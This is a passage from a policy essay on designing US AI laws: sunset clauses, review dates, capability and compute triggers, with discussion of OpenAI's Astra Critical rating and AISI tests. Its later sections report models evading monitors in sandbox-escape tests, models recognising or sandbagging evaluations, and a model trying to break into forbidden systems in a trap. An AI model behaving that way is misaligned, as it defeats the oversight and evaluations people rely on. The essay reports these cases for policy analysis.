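Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that the limit should be strict today. They think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing. They finished this version of the paper in June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That attack also taught people something about AI's dangers, but it harmed companies that had not agreed to take part.

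### What the simple model omits

Many of the proposals before Congress would change when AI arrives, which the simple model assumes policy can't affect. Suppose a pause began immediately and postponed every possible arrival date by two years. With a one-year median, the chance that AI would arrive before a three-year law took effect would fall from 87.5% to 50%. With a three-year median it would fall from 50% to 21%, and with a 25-year median from 8% to 3%. A measure that takes effect quickly can therefore make a slower one worthwhile, and this matters most to people with very short timelines.

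Delay isn't automatically safer, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts. In this scenario, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and doing safety research. Running a powerful model is dangerous for as long as the company does it, and each step to a stronger model adds further danger. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the danger from running models unless the company uses the extra time for effective safety research.

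Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development takes 18 months at full speed. Computing quotas that stretched development to 30 months would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. A policy that put all computing power into safety first, and kept most of it there while development resumed, would reduce the chance to 8% if safety research was at least 69% as productive as those judgments imply. Under that policy, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan stresses that these numbers are judgments, not estimates, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. A legislator who wants to slow AI down therefore needs a view about what researchers would do with the extra time, as well as an expected arrival date.

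H probably depends on the date too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, later progress will probably be faster, governments will have less time to respond, and the risk of AI taking over will be higher than if automation comes in 2035 or 2045. Early automation would therefore leave more harm to prevent. If H were twice as large for a three-year median as for a 25-year one, the gap in the simple model would grow from 3.4-fold to nearly sevenfold. But hurried oversight might prevent a smaller share of the harm, which would narrow the gap.

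Finally, the model includes only the harm that oversight prevents when advanced AI arrives. Inspectors might stop cyberattacks or dangerous failures by weaker systems in the meantime. If oversight cost $10 billion a year but prevented $4 billion of such damage, its net cost would be $6 billion, and H could be 40% smaller and still justify starting now. If it prevented $10 billion or more, it would pay for itself before advanced AI existed. Marcus's case for an AI agency relies largely on this kind of benefit.

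## Laws that expire: sunset clauses

A legislature that can't agree on when advanced AI will arrive can still regulate it for a fixed time. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, while an ordinary law stays in force until they repeal it. This difference matters in Congress because most bills fail. Renewing or repealing a law requires agreement from the House, the president and usually 60 senators, so opponents have several chances to block it.

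A sunset clause can appeal to people with very different timelines. Someone with a 25-year median who thinks an early law will mostly do damage gets an end date without having to win a repeal, while someone with a three-year median gets rules during the years that worry them most. In the simple model of starting now or later, with a ten-year median, a flaw that lasts 20 years raises the ratio of harm to yearly cost needed to justify an early law to 59. If a sunset removes the flaw after three years and Congress keeps the rest of the law, the ratio is 26.

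### Temporary laws as a way of learning

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended temporary laws as a response to newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about a danger when the public first demands action, and they may overreact to a shocking event. A temporary law lets them act in stages and use what they learn before committing to a lasting policy. Opponents also have less reason to fight a law that will end soon, but its supporters must later assemble a majority again to keep it.

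Sofia Ranchordás, another legal scholar, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental law applies a rule for a limited time to some people or places, so that lawmakers can compare the results before extending it to everyone. Ranchordás stresses that temporary laws of either kind need a proper evaluation before they end.

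Congress could hardly run such an experiment on frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Comparing states is a rough substitute. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits of large developers while California does not, so researchers could look for differences in what companies disclose. A federal law that overrode both states' laws would end the comparison.

### The Great American AI Act

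The most complete American proposal for temporary AI rules is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It covers subjects as different as school programmes and layoffs, but its main provisions impose duties on frontier developers.

Section 111 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers, including some smaller ones, would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.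 Federal and state attorneys general could enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

Under section 112, the large companies would have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. The auditors would check whether a company followed its own plan and whether the plan was good enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with another every six months. CAISI's authorised funding would rise to $100 million a year, from a current appropriation of $15 million.

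In return, section 121 would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws such as those on product liability would still apply. The line between regulating development and regulating use may be hard to draw. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) points to a case in which the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain meat. The court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be overridden if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

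In their summary, the sponsors mention an expiry date only for the override of state law. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that sections 111 and 112 would also lapse after three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the provisions establishing CAISI would end at the same time. Congress could renew any of them.

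*Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, justifies the time limit on the override by saying it would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law changed. This argument is close to Gersen's and doesn't depend on a forecast. It fits less well with the sponsors' hope, in an article launching the draft, that a bipartisan law would be "built to last".

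The Cato Institute's main criticism was that three years is too short. It argued that the government would set up a licensing system, recruit technical staff and write rules, then dismantle all of it if renewal failed for political reasons. The think tank usually opposes heavy regulation, but it preferred predictable rules to the improvised export controls that had forced Anthropic to withdraw models that month.

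Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, feared that the override would last too long. It would block state laws that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI will probably be more dangerous and politicians more willing to act. Congress might also leave its 2026 rules in place indefinitely, since it has found it much harder than the states have to pass AI laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed up to that point, but thought its broad override made it harmful overall.

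Cato and Bullock also agree that regulatory expertise takes time to build, which counts against a short sunset for the institutions. Bullock argues that the federal government can't build it in days or months, and so should begin well before it needs it. An expert might hesitate to leave a well-paid job in industry for an office that could lose its legal basis within three years. Private auditors would have a similar problem, because the law would guarantee demand for their services for only about two years.

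### What a three-year window covers

Under the simple model's curve, someone with a three-year median timeline would see a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives while a three-year law is still in force. That chance falls to 19% with a ten-year median and 8% with a 25-year median.

| Median | Arrives before the law expires | Arrives while audits are under way (years 1 to 3) | Arrives in the three years after expiry | Arrives later than that |
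|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 29% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 years | 19% | 12% | 15% | 66% |
| 25 years | 8% | 5% | 7% | 85% |

Even someone with a three-year median would think advanced AI will probably arrive outside the audit period, because the audits take a year to begin. The draft could partly fix this by starting the three-year clock when the first audit is due, which would raise that person's estimated chance of arrival during the audits from 29% to 40%.

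If the clock on a sunset clause starts too early, a law could expire before some of its duties take effect. For example, a three-year sunset counted from the day the EU's AI Act entered into force would expire four months before the Act's first high-risk duties began.

Renewal would help people with short timelines most. Suppose Congress voted on renewing the law every three years, with an 80% chance of renewal each time, and never revived it once it had lapsed. The chance that the law would be in force when advanced AI arrived would be 83% if the median forecast for its arrival were three years away, 54% if it were ten years and 30% if it were 25. Someone who fears advanced AI but expects it late would therefore have good reason to want a permanent law, since a temporary one would have to survive many votes before it was needed most.

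If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, let it expire in March 2030, and advanced AI arrived that June, developers could by then have stopped publishing their safety plans and stopped being audited. California could probably enforce its old law again, unless it had repealed it, but it would have spent three years unable to strengthen its rules. Congress would have to rebuild the federal system during the emergency, which might take longer than the emergency lasted.

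Companies could also plan around a fixed expiry date. A developer that expected an auditor to object to a risky model could delay the model's release by a few months until the audits ended.

### The same date on a duty and on a ban

A sunset on a company's duties reassures people who think regulation is premature, because the duties stop binding developers when they lapse. People who think regulation is urgent are reassured by a sunset on the override of state law, since states can regulate developers again once it expires.

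Someone with a short timeline will therefore want the federal duties to last and the override of state laws to end soon. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have overridden state laws without imposing federal duties. Someone with a three-year median would have seen a 90% chance of advanced AI arriving before the moratorium ended, compared with 50% for someone with a ten-year median and 24% for someone with a 25-year median.

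The Great American AI Act would end both at once, but a later Congress could renew one without the other:

| What Congress renews | Rules aimed at AI development afterwards |
|---|---|
| Duties and override | Federal rules only |
| Duties only | Federal rules and any state rules |
| Override only | None, apart from any other federal law |
| Neither | State rules only, roughly as in 2026 |

Combining the override with the duties gives each side a reason to return to the negotiations. Companies that dislike fifty sets of rules would want to renew the override, and safety advocates would want to renew the duties. Each side's bargaining power would depend on the states. If many states had strict laws ready to pass in 2030, companies would concede a lot to get a renewal. If few did, companies might be content to let everything lapse.

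Congress could plausibly renew only the override, which would be the worst result for supporters of oversight. A few rich companies would gain directly from the override, while the benefits of safety audits would be spread over the whole public, most of whom would never hear of the audits. Congress could reduce this danger by making the override apply only while the federal duties are in force. A later Congress could still remove that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

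Congress has already made one temporary override of state law permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The Center for American Progress (2025) points out that supporters of overriding state AI laws often cite this act, although it covered a single, well-defined activity. Its history also shows that states can't rely on a three-year limit when an industry wants it removed.

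### How American sunsets have ended

Some temporary laws end even though many lawmakers want to keep them. In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on making many semi-automatic weapons, and magazines that held more than ten rounds, for civilians. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the ban to another gun bill, but then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September without its opponents having to pass a bill.

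Ten years of the assault weapons ban also produced less evidence than a sunset clause is supposed to provide. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), Koper, Woods and Roth thought it was too early to judge the ban's effect on gun violence, partly because the law let people keep the weapons and magazines they already owned. A three-year AI law would be even harder to judge, because in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, three years without a disaster are very weak evidence of safety. Congress would have to judge the law by what its auditors found and what companies changed as a result.

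The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on September 30, 2025, just as the government shut down, even though it had broad support in both parties. The law protects companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks. Senator Rand Paul had blocked a simple extension because he wanted new limits on a federal cybersecurity agency that he accused of suppressing speech. Congress revived the law in November with the bill that ended the shutdown, but only for a few months. In June 2026, DLA Piper noted that its protections were due to expire again that September. The draft Great American AI Act would have extended them to 2035, while its own AI rules would have expired after three years.

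That gap lasted about six weeks, and companies could share much of the missed information afterward. A six-week gap in oversight could matter far more if it came while a developer was training the first model able to escape its control.

Some surveillance powers have outlasted their original expiry dates. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it then kept renewing. Intelligence agencies could warn that an attack might follow if a power lapsed, and few politicians wanted to be blamed for one. Members of Congress could also call each extension temporary, which made it easier to vote for.

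After Colorado adopted a general sunset law for its agencies in 1976, about three dozen states followed within five years. Legislatures then spent a great deal of time reviewing agencies but abolished few important ones, and several states gave up the process. An AI law with a sunset clause may likewise be renewed past its end date, which matters to anyone who accepts the law only because it is temporary.

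But the surveillance deadlines did produce one substantial reform. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of the temporary provisions to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That provision was due to expire in June 2015, so the agencies' supporters needed a new law, and reformers made ending bulk collection one of their conditions for supporting it. The sunset gave Congress a reason to act on what the public had learned, as Gersen's theory would predict. The provision lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on another renewal.

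Lawmakers can use the same leverage to raise money. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued that temporary tax breaks let members of Congress extract campaign contributions and lobbying from the same companies whenever a break was about to expire. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. AI companies are rich enough to be attractive targets, and a three-year cycle would bring them back to Washington often. The companies would probably have better access to the negotiations than the people the law protects.

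These cases suggest that a law survives its sunset when someone powerful needs it. Intelligence agencies campaigned to keep surveillance powers, and telephone and internet companies campaigned to keep the tax ban. The auditors in the Great American AI Act would have a financial interest in renewal, but they would be new and small. CAISI could argue for renewal from inside the government, though its own legal basis would be expiring too. Unless an alarming incident occurred shortly before the deadline, the frontier duties seem more likely to lapse like the weapons ban than to be renewed like the Patriot Act.

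### What Congress has in front of it

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the June draft's frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), rather than introducing the whole draft as a single bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger package. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

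The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no three-year sunset or other end date for either the developers' duties or the override of state law. However, the override is much narrower, covering only disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risks rather than all state laws on AI development.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the override in the first version. He quotes Bullock calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". This suggests that Bullock, at least, cared more about the override's breadth than its duration. Still, under a permanent override, if the federal audits turned out to be weak, no state could require better ones until Congress acted.

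Obernolte's and Trahan's change also means that congressional inaction would help supporters of the duties rather than opponents. If Congress deadlocked, the duties would have ended in about 2030 under the June draft, but they would continue under the FRONTIER Act. That suits anyone who thinks advanced AI is more likely to arrive after 2030 than before, including many people with long timelines and everyone with a ten-year median on the simple curve. A sceptic who accepted the June draft because the duties would expire has lost the main concession.

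As introduced in September 2025, the testing bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would end its programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The chance that advanced AI arrives within those seven years is about 80% if the median forecast is three years away, 38% if it is ten years away and 18% if it is 25 years away. Seven years would also give the Energy Department time to run several generations of tests before Congress had to judge them.

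The FRONTIER Act uses expiry dates for its strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. During that time the company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would end after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day.

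These deadlines avoid some weaknesses of the older American sunsets. One official can renew an order, so an unrelated Senate dispute can't end it. The official also has to give reasons that a federal court can review, which makes automatic renewal harder. Because the general duties continue when an order lapses, auditors and incident reports would still supply evidence for the next decision.

The weakness is that a suspension could lapse after 90 days even if the model were no safer. A secretary who disliked the policy, or was under pressure from the company, could end a suspension by doing nothing. The bill would require the secretary to explain the lapse to several congressional committees within seven days, but by then the company could already have restarted the model.

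## Laws that respond to evidence: review dates and triggers

Setting the length of a sunset clause still requires a guess about when advanced AI will arrive. Lawmakers can avoid the guess by agreeing on a condition instead of a date. Suppose two senators agree that developers should face strict duties once AI can do most AI research unaided, and that this will happen about two years before advanced AI arrives. If one senator's median forecast for advanced AI is three years away and the other's is 25, the first sees an even chance that the duties will apply within one year, and the second sees an even chance that they will apply within 23. Both can vote for the same law, because each expects the duties to apply only when they are justified.

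The bargain fails if the senators disagree about which condition matters. It also fails if the condition gives too little warning, for example two years' notice when the oversight system takes three years to build.

Legislatures can make a law respond to evidence by including a review clause or a trigger. After a review, someone still has to decide whether to change the law, while a trigger carries out a decision that the legislature made in advance.

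### Reviews at fixed dates

The review clause in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, is *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, and then recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's entry for this duty, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the Legislature as the report's recipient and gives no end date.

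These definitions determine who has to obey the law. According to a California Assembly analysis, the most extensive duties fall on developers that use a very large amount of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a small company learned to build equally dangerous models cheaply, the department could recommend that the law cover it, but only the Legislature could make that change.

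The review can require officials to look at the evidence and put a recommendation on record, which makes inaction harder to excuse, but legislators still don't have to vote. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by letting a state agency change the computing threshold on its own from January 2027, although a separate test based on training cost would have remained. That is faster, but it gives officials the kind of discretion that Ball distrusts.

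An annual review can also be slow. New California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass. A breakthrough in February 2027 would first appear in the January 2028 report, and a new definition would apply from January 2029, 23 months after the breakthrough. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity task the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the best models could complete tasks about 30 times longer by the end of the 23 months.

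The draft Great American AI Act proposed a similar review of its definitions, starting in 2028. Its main duties would have lapsed three years after enactment, so Congress would have had little time to use the results. The draft would also have required each large developer to review its own safety plan at least once a year, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A company can usually review its plan much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it also has more incentive to conclude that the plan is fine.

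### Why the 10²⁶ threshold ages

The most common trigger in American AI law is the amount of computing power used to train a model. Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Computing power has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and the number is hard to dispute. Computing power is also a fair guide to who can afford to comply. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023.

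That price falls as chips improve. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost about $25 million by 2028, and the law would start to cover much smaller companies. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs.

A dangerous model may also need less training than the threshold, and the cost test doesn't solve that problem. "Reasoning" models gain some of their ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Developers also find more efficient methods. AISI found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models on cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months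 ago*.

A fixed number can therefore cover both too many companies and too few dangerous models. It is also no use as a warning that advanced AI is near, since Sacks estimates that the leading models already exceed 10²⁶ by a factor of ten. The threshold still helps to identify which companies a law covers. But New York, Illinois and the federal draft largely share California's definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so if the threshold is out of date in California, it is probably out of date in the others too.

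### If-then commitments

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he was then a visiting scholar. An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until the company had shown that its safeguards stopped requests for such help.

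*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) proposed six future capabilities that might deserve preparation and commitments in advance. Karnofsky intended such commitments to prepare for severe risks without slowing AI unnecessarily before those risks exist. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page, he has since joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of such commitments.

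Companies had begun to work this way before the essay appeared. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rates models as "High" or "Critical" in several areas and requires stronger safeguards at each level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

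Someone with a long timeline can accept this arrangement more easily than a ban, because a company whose models never become dangerous never has to pay for the strictest safeguards. But the commitments are voluntary. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and can amend the framework, so a legislature that wanted a reliable trigger would have to take over at least some of those jobs.

### Duties that start when compliance is cheap

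O'Keefe and Frazier, who describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the argument over regulating AI, propose a trigger based on the cost of complying with a law instead of the danger of a model. They expect AI to take over much of the compliance work, such as running safety tests, watching for security incidents and writing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a law now that takes effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. They call this an "automatability trigger".

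Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, models that could greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for that ability currently depends heavily on human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that

- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
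- was available to every covered company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- and produced a summary that a person could easily check.

The numbers are placeholders, but a trigger needs this level of detail. Even with a 1% error rate, about half of a test's warnings could be false. If companies tested 1,000 models and ten were dangerous, the test would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten more.

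The proposal addresses Sacks's complaint about fixed costs better than an exemption for small companies would, because it limits the cost for everyone. It could also change when to start. In the simple model of starting now or later, the example's ratio of harm to yearly cost was 20, too low for someone with a 25-year median to start now. If automation cut the yearly cost by 80%, the ratio would be 100, and everyone in that model's first table should start immediately. The real saving would be smaller, because AI can't remove every cost. O'Keefe and Frazier point out, for instance, that it wouldn't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before release or physically guard a data centre.

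They also concede that the duties could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before cheap compliance, which is a serious weakness for anyone who expects those capabilities soon. The technology is also less developed than the proposal might suggest. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, think automated compliance is the only realistic way for AI systems to keep up with regulation, but they say researchers have yet to specify how the algorithms should work. A legislature could reduce the risk of a late start by adding a second trigger. The duties would then start when compliance became cheap or when tests found the dangerous capability, whichever happened first.

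### A trigger based on AI research

A trigger for the most disputed danger, AI that rapidly improves AI, could be based on the share of AI research tasks that models complete unaided. Both sides have reason to accept this indicator. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on automated research, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would count against their thesis. The design below is an illustration, and it would require Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, powers it lacks today.

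| Part of the law | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of research tasks, each taking a skilled person four to eight hours, that a developer's best model completes unaided |
| Measurer | CAISI and licensed outside evaluators, using 400 tasks every quarter |
| Threshold | 70% in two tests a month apart |
| Consequence | Evaluators work inside the company, and the model may not help to build its successors for 90 days, or afterwards without approved monitoring |
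| Appeal | A technical panel rules within 30 days, while the duties stay in force |
| Exit | The approval requirement ends once the company's monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts in two consecutive quarters |

OpenAI's published figures cover only work that researchers chose to delegate to AI. To measure the indicator, evaluators should instead draw tasks at random from everything a developer's researchers do, including work they don't delegate, and test the developer's best model even if it isn't for sale.

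The mix of tasks also matters, because OpenAI's agents did far better at checking training runs (79%) than at complex coding (25%). If checking training runs made up 80% of a test and complex coding 20%, the overall score would be 68%. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would score 36%. The law should therefore set the mix before anyone knows the results.

**Threshold.** If AI instantly did 70% of the work and the rest took people as long as before, research would go at most about 3.3 times as fast. A lower threshold would catch smaller accelerations but would also restrict companies whose progress had barely sped up. Requiring two tests reduces the chance that a model passes by luck. A model with a true success rate of 66% would score 70% or more in about 5% of 400-task tests, but twice in a row only about 0.25% of the time.

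The law also needs a lower threshold, at which CAISI starts hiring evaluators and writing detailed rules. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of this length rose by about three percentage points a month between March and October. If that continued and CAISI needed a year to prepare, it would have to start when the score was about 32%. OpenAI's agents have already passed that score on the company's own measure. A random sample of tasks would probably give a lower score, and progress might stall. If it did stall, the government would have wasted only some salaries and planning, because the restrictions on companies would not have taken effect.

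A company should be able to appeal on the grounds that evaluators graded answers wrongly or gave the model too much help. It shouldn't be able to reopen the question of whether a score of 70% is dangerous, because the trigger is meant to settle that beforehand. Congress could change the threshold at an annual review, but any increase would apply only to later models.

The condition for lifting a triggered rule can't be a fall in the capability score, because models rarely become less capable. It has to be better protection, which may be difficult to achieve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, evaded a monitor with access only to their actions more often than earlier models had.

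### What happened when a model reached "Critical"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

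On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but because of the attack on Hugging Face, not because of the threshold. OpenAI then judged the safeguards good enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stricter refusals for users it considered high-risk, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

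The commitment did affect OpenAI's actions. The company had published its framework years earlier, and it announced a commercially awkward result and strengthened its protections before release. But only 25 days passed between the first warning and the judgment that Astra was safe enough to release, and OpenAI made both decisions. A regulator that started hiring on August 7 would have had no say in either.

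Outside evidence supports the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult cybersecurity challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. On December 1, AISI published a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that it finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and that AISI thought the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

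AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". The success rate went from zero to 100% between one model and the next, so a lower threshold at 50% would have given no advance warning. The research-task trigger should work better because scores on a varied set of tasks tend to rise more gradually, but it could also fail if scores jumped suddenly.

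AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and OpenAI launched it the following week, but the public did not learn the result until AISI published it about two weeks after the launch. The result triggered no legal duty, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. In October 2026, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, but added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

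### When a trigger fires too late

A trigger that applies to frontier developers gives regulators only as much time as others need to catch up. If downloadable models reach the same cyber ability four to seven months later, defenders have about that long to prepare, and a regulator that needs a year will finish after anyone can obtain the capability. AISI cautions that the measured gap doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps, so the delay could be longer. Even so, lawmakers can safely postpone a restriction until a trigger fires only if the people who will enforce it are already in place. Lawmakers who also postpone the agency to save money are relying on a forecast that progress will be slow after the trigger.

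### Missing data and disputed thresholds

Companies control most of the evidence that a trigger on AI research would need. A developer that wanted to stay below the 70% threshold could stop recording which tasks its models complete, give evaluators a weaker model, or allow the model too little time. The law could discourage this by treating a company that refuses access as though its model had reached the threshold. That would address open refusals, but it is harder to detect when a company quietly fails to bring out a model's full abilities, so evaluators would need their own staff who know how to bring them out.

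A government tester can also stop supplying data. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and it resumed most of its work only around October 1 (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating during that gap. A law that depended on AISI alone could not have been triggered when it was most needed, which is a good reason to license more than one tester.

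People may also dispute a threshold once a model has crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, and that companies should therefore pause. A company could reply that "looks like" is too vague, or that the behaviour appeared only in an artificial test.

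Such replies are sometimes fair, because a threshold written in ignorance may be wrong. The Turing test, for example, would have been a poor threshold, since little changed when AI passed it. But a threshold that lawmakers can revise whenever it becomes inconvenient doesn't bind anyone. A company would have had plenty of grounds to dispute the Zero Energy result, since AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A statute would need to specify whether a test run under those conditions counts. Testing without safeguards makes sense if the law is meant to address theft of the model or loss of control, because a thief could remove the safeguards. It makes less sense for judging what an ordinary customer can do.

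### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary work. In an AISI test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to trust.

The danger with a capability threshold is that a model deliberately does badly on the tests, so the trigger fires late or not at all. The research-task indicator has some protection against this, because evaluators could hide test tasks among a model's normal assignments and compare its test scores with its performance on real work. If the model did much better on real work, the law could count the higher figure.

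Tests of good behaviour are more vulnerable to a model that recognises it is being tested. In a trap modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of OpenAI's tests, while Astra never tried. Astra may have been more obedient, but it would have produced the same result if it had recognised the trap. This is why, under the exit condition in the worked trigger, evaluators test the company's monitors by telling a model to attempt sabotage, instead of waiting for it to misbehave. A model that didn't try its hardest could still make the monitors look better than they are, so it would be reasonable to demand stronger evidence to lift the duties than to start them.

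## Measures that make sense under both short and long timelines

Some measures are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives, so lawmakers can adopt them without agreeing on a date or trusting a trigger. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, is the best evidence that people with very different forecasts can agree on such measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team wrote it with Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who brought the group together.

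The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. This makes their agreement more convincing than a compromise they had set out to reach. However, all six writers study AI for a living and none of them opposes regulation in general, so their list might not satisfy a senator who opposes it.

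### What both sides want governments to do

The essay gives some of the reasons in this table, and the others follow from what each side has argued elsewhere.

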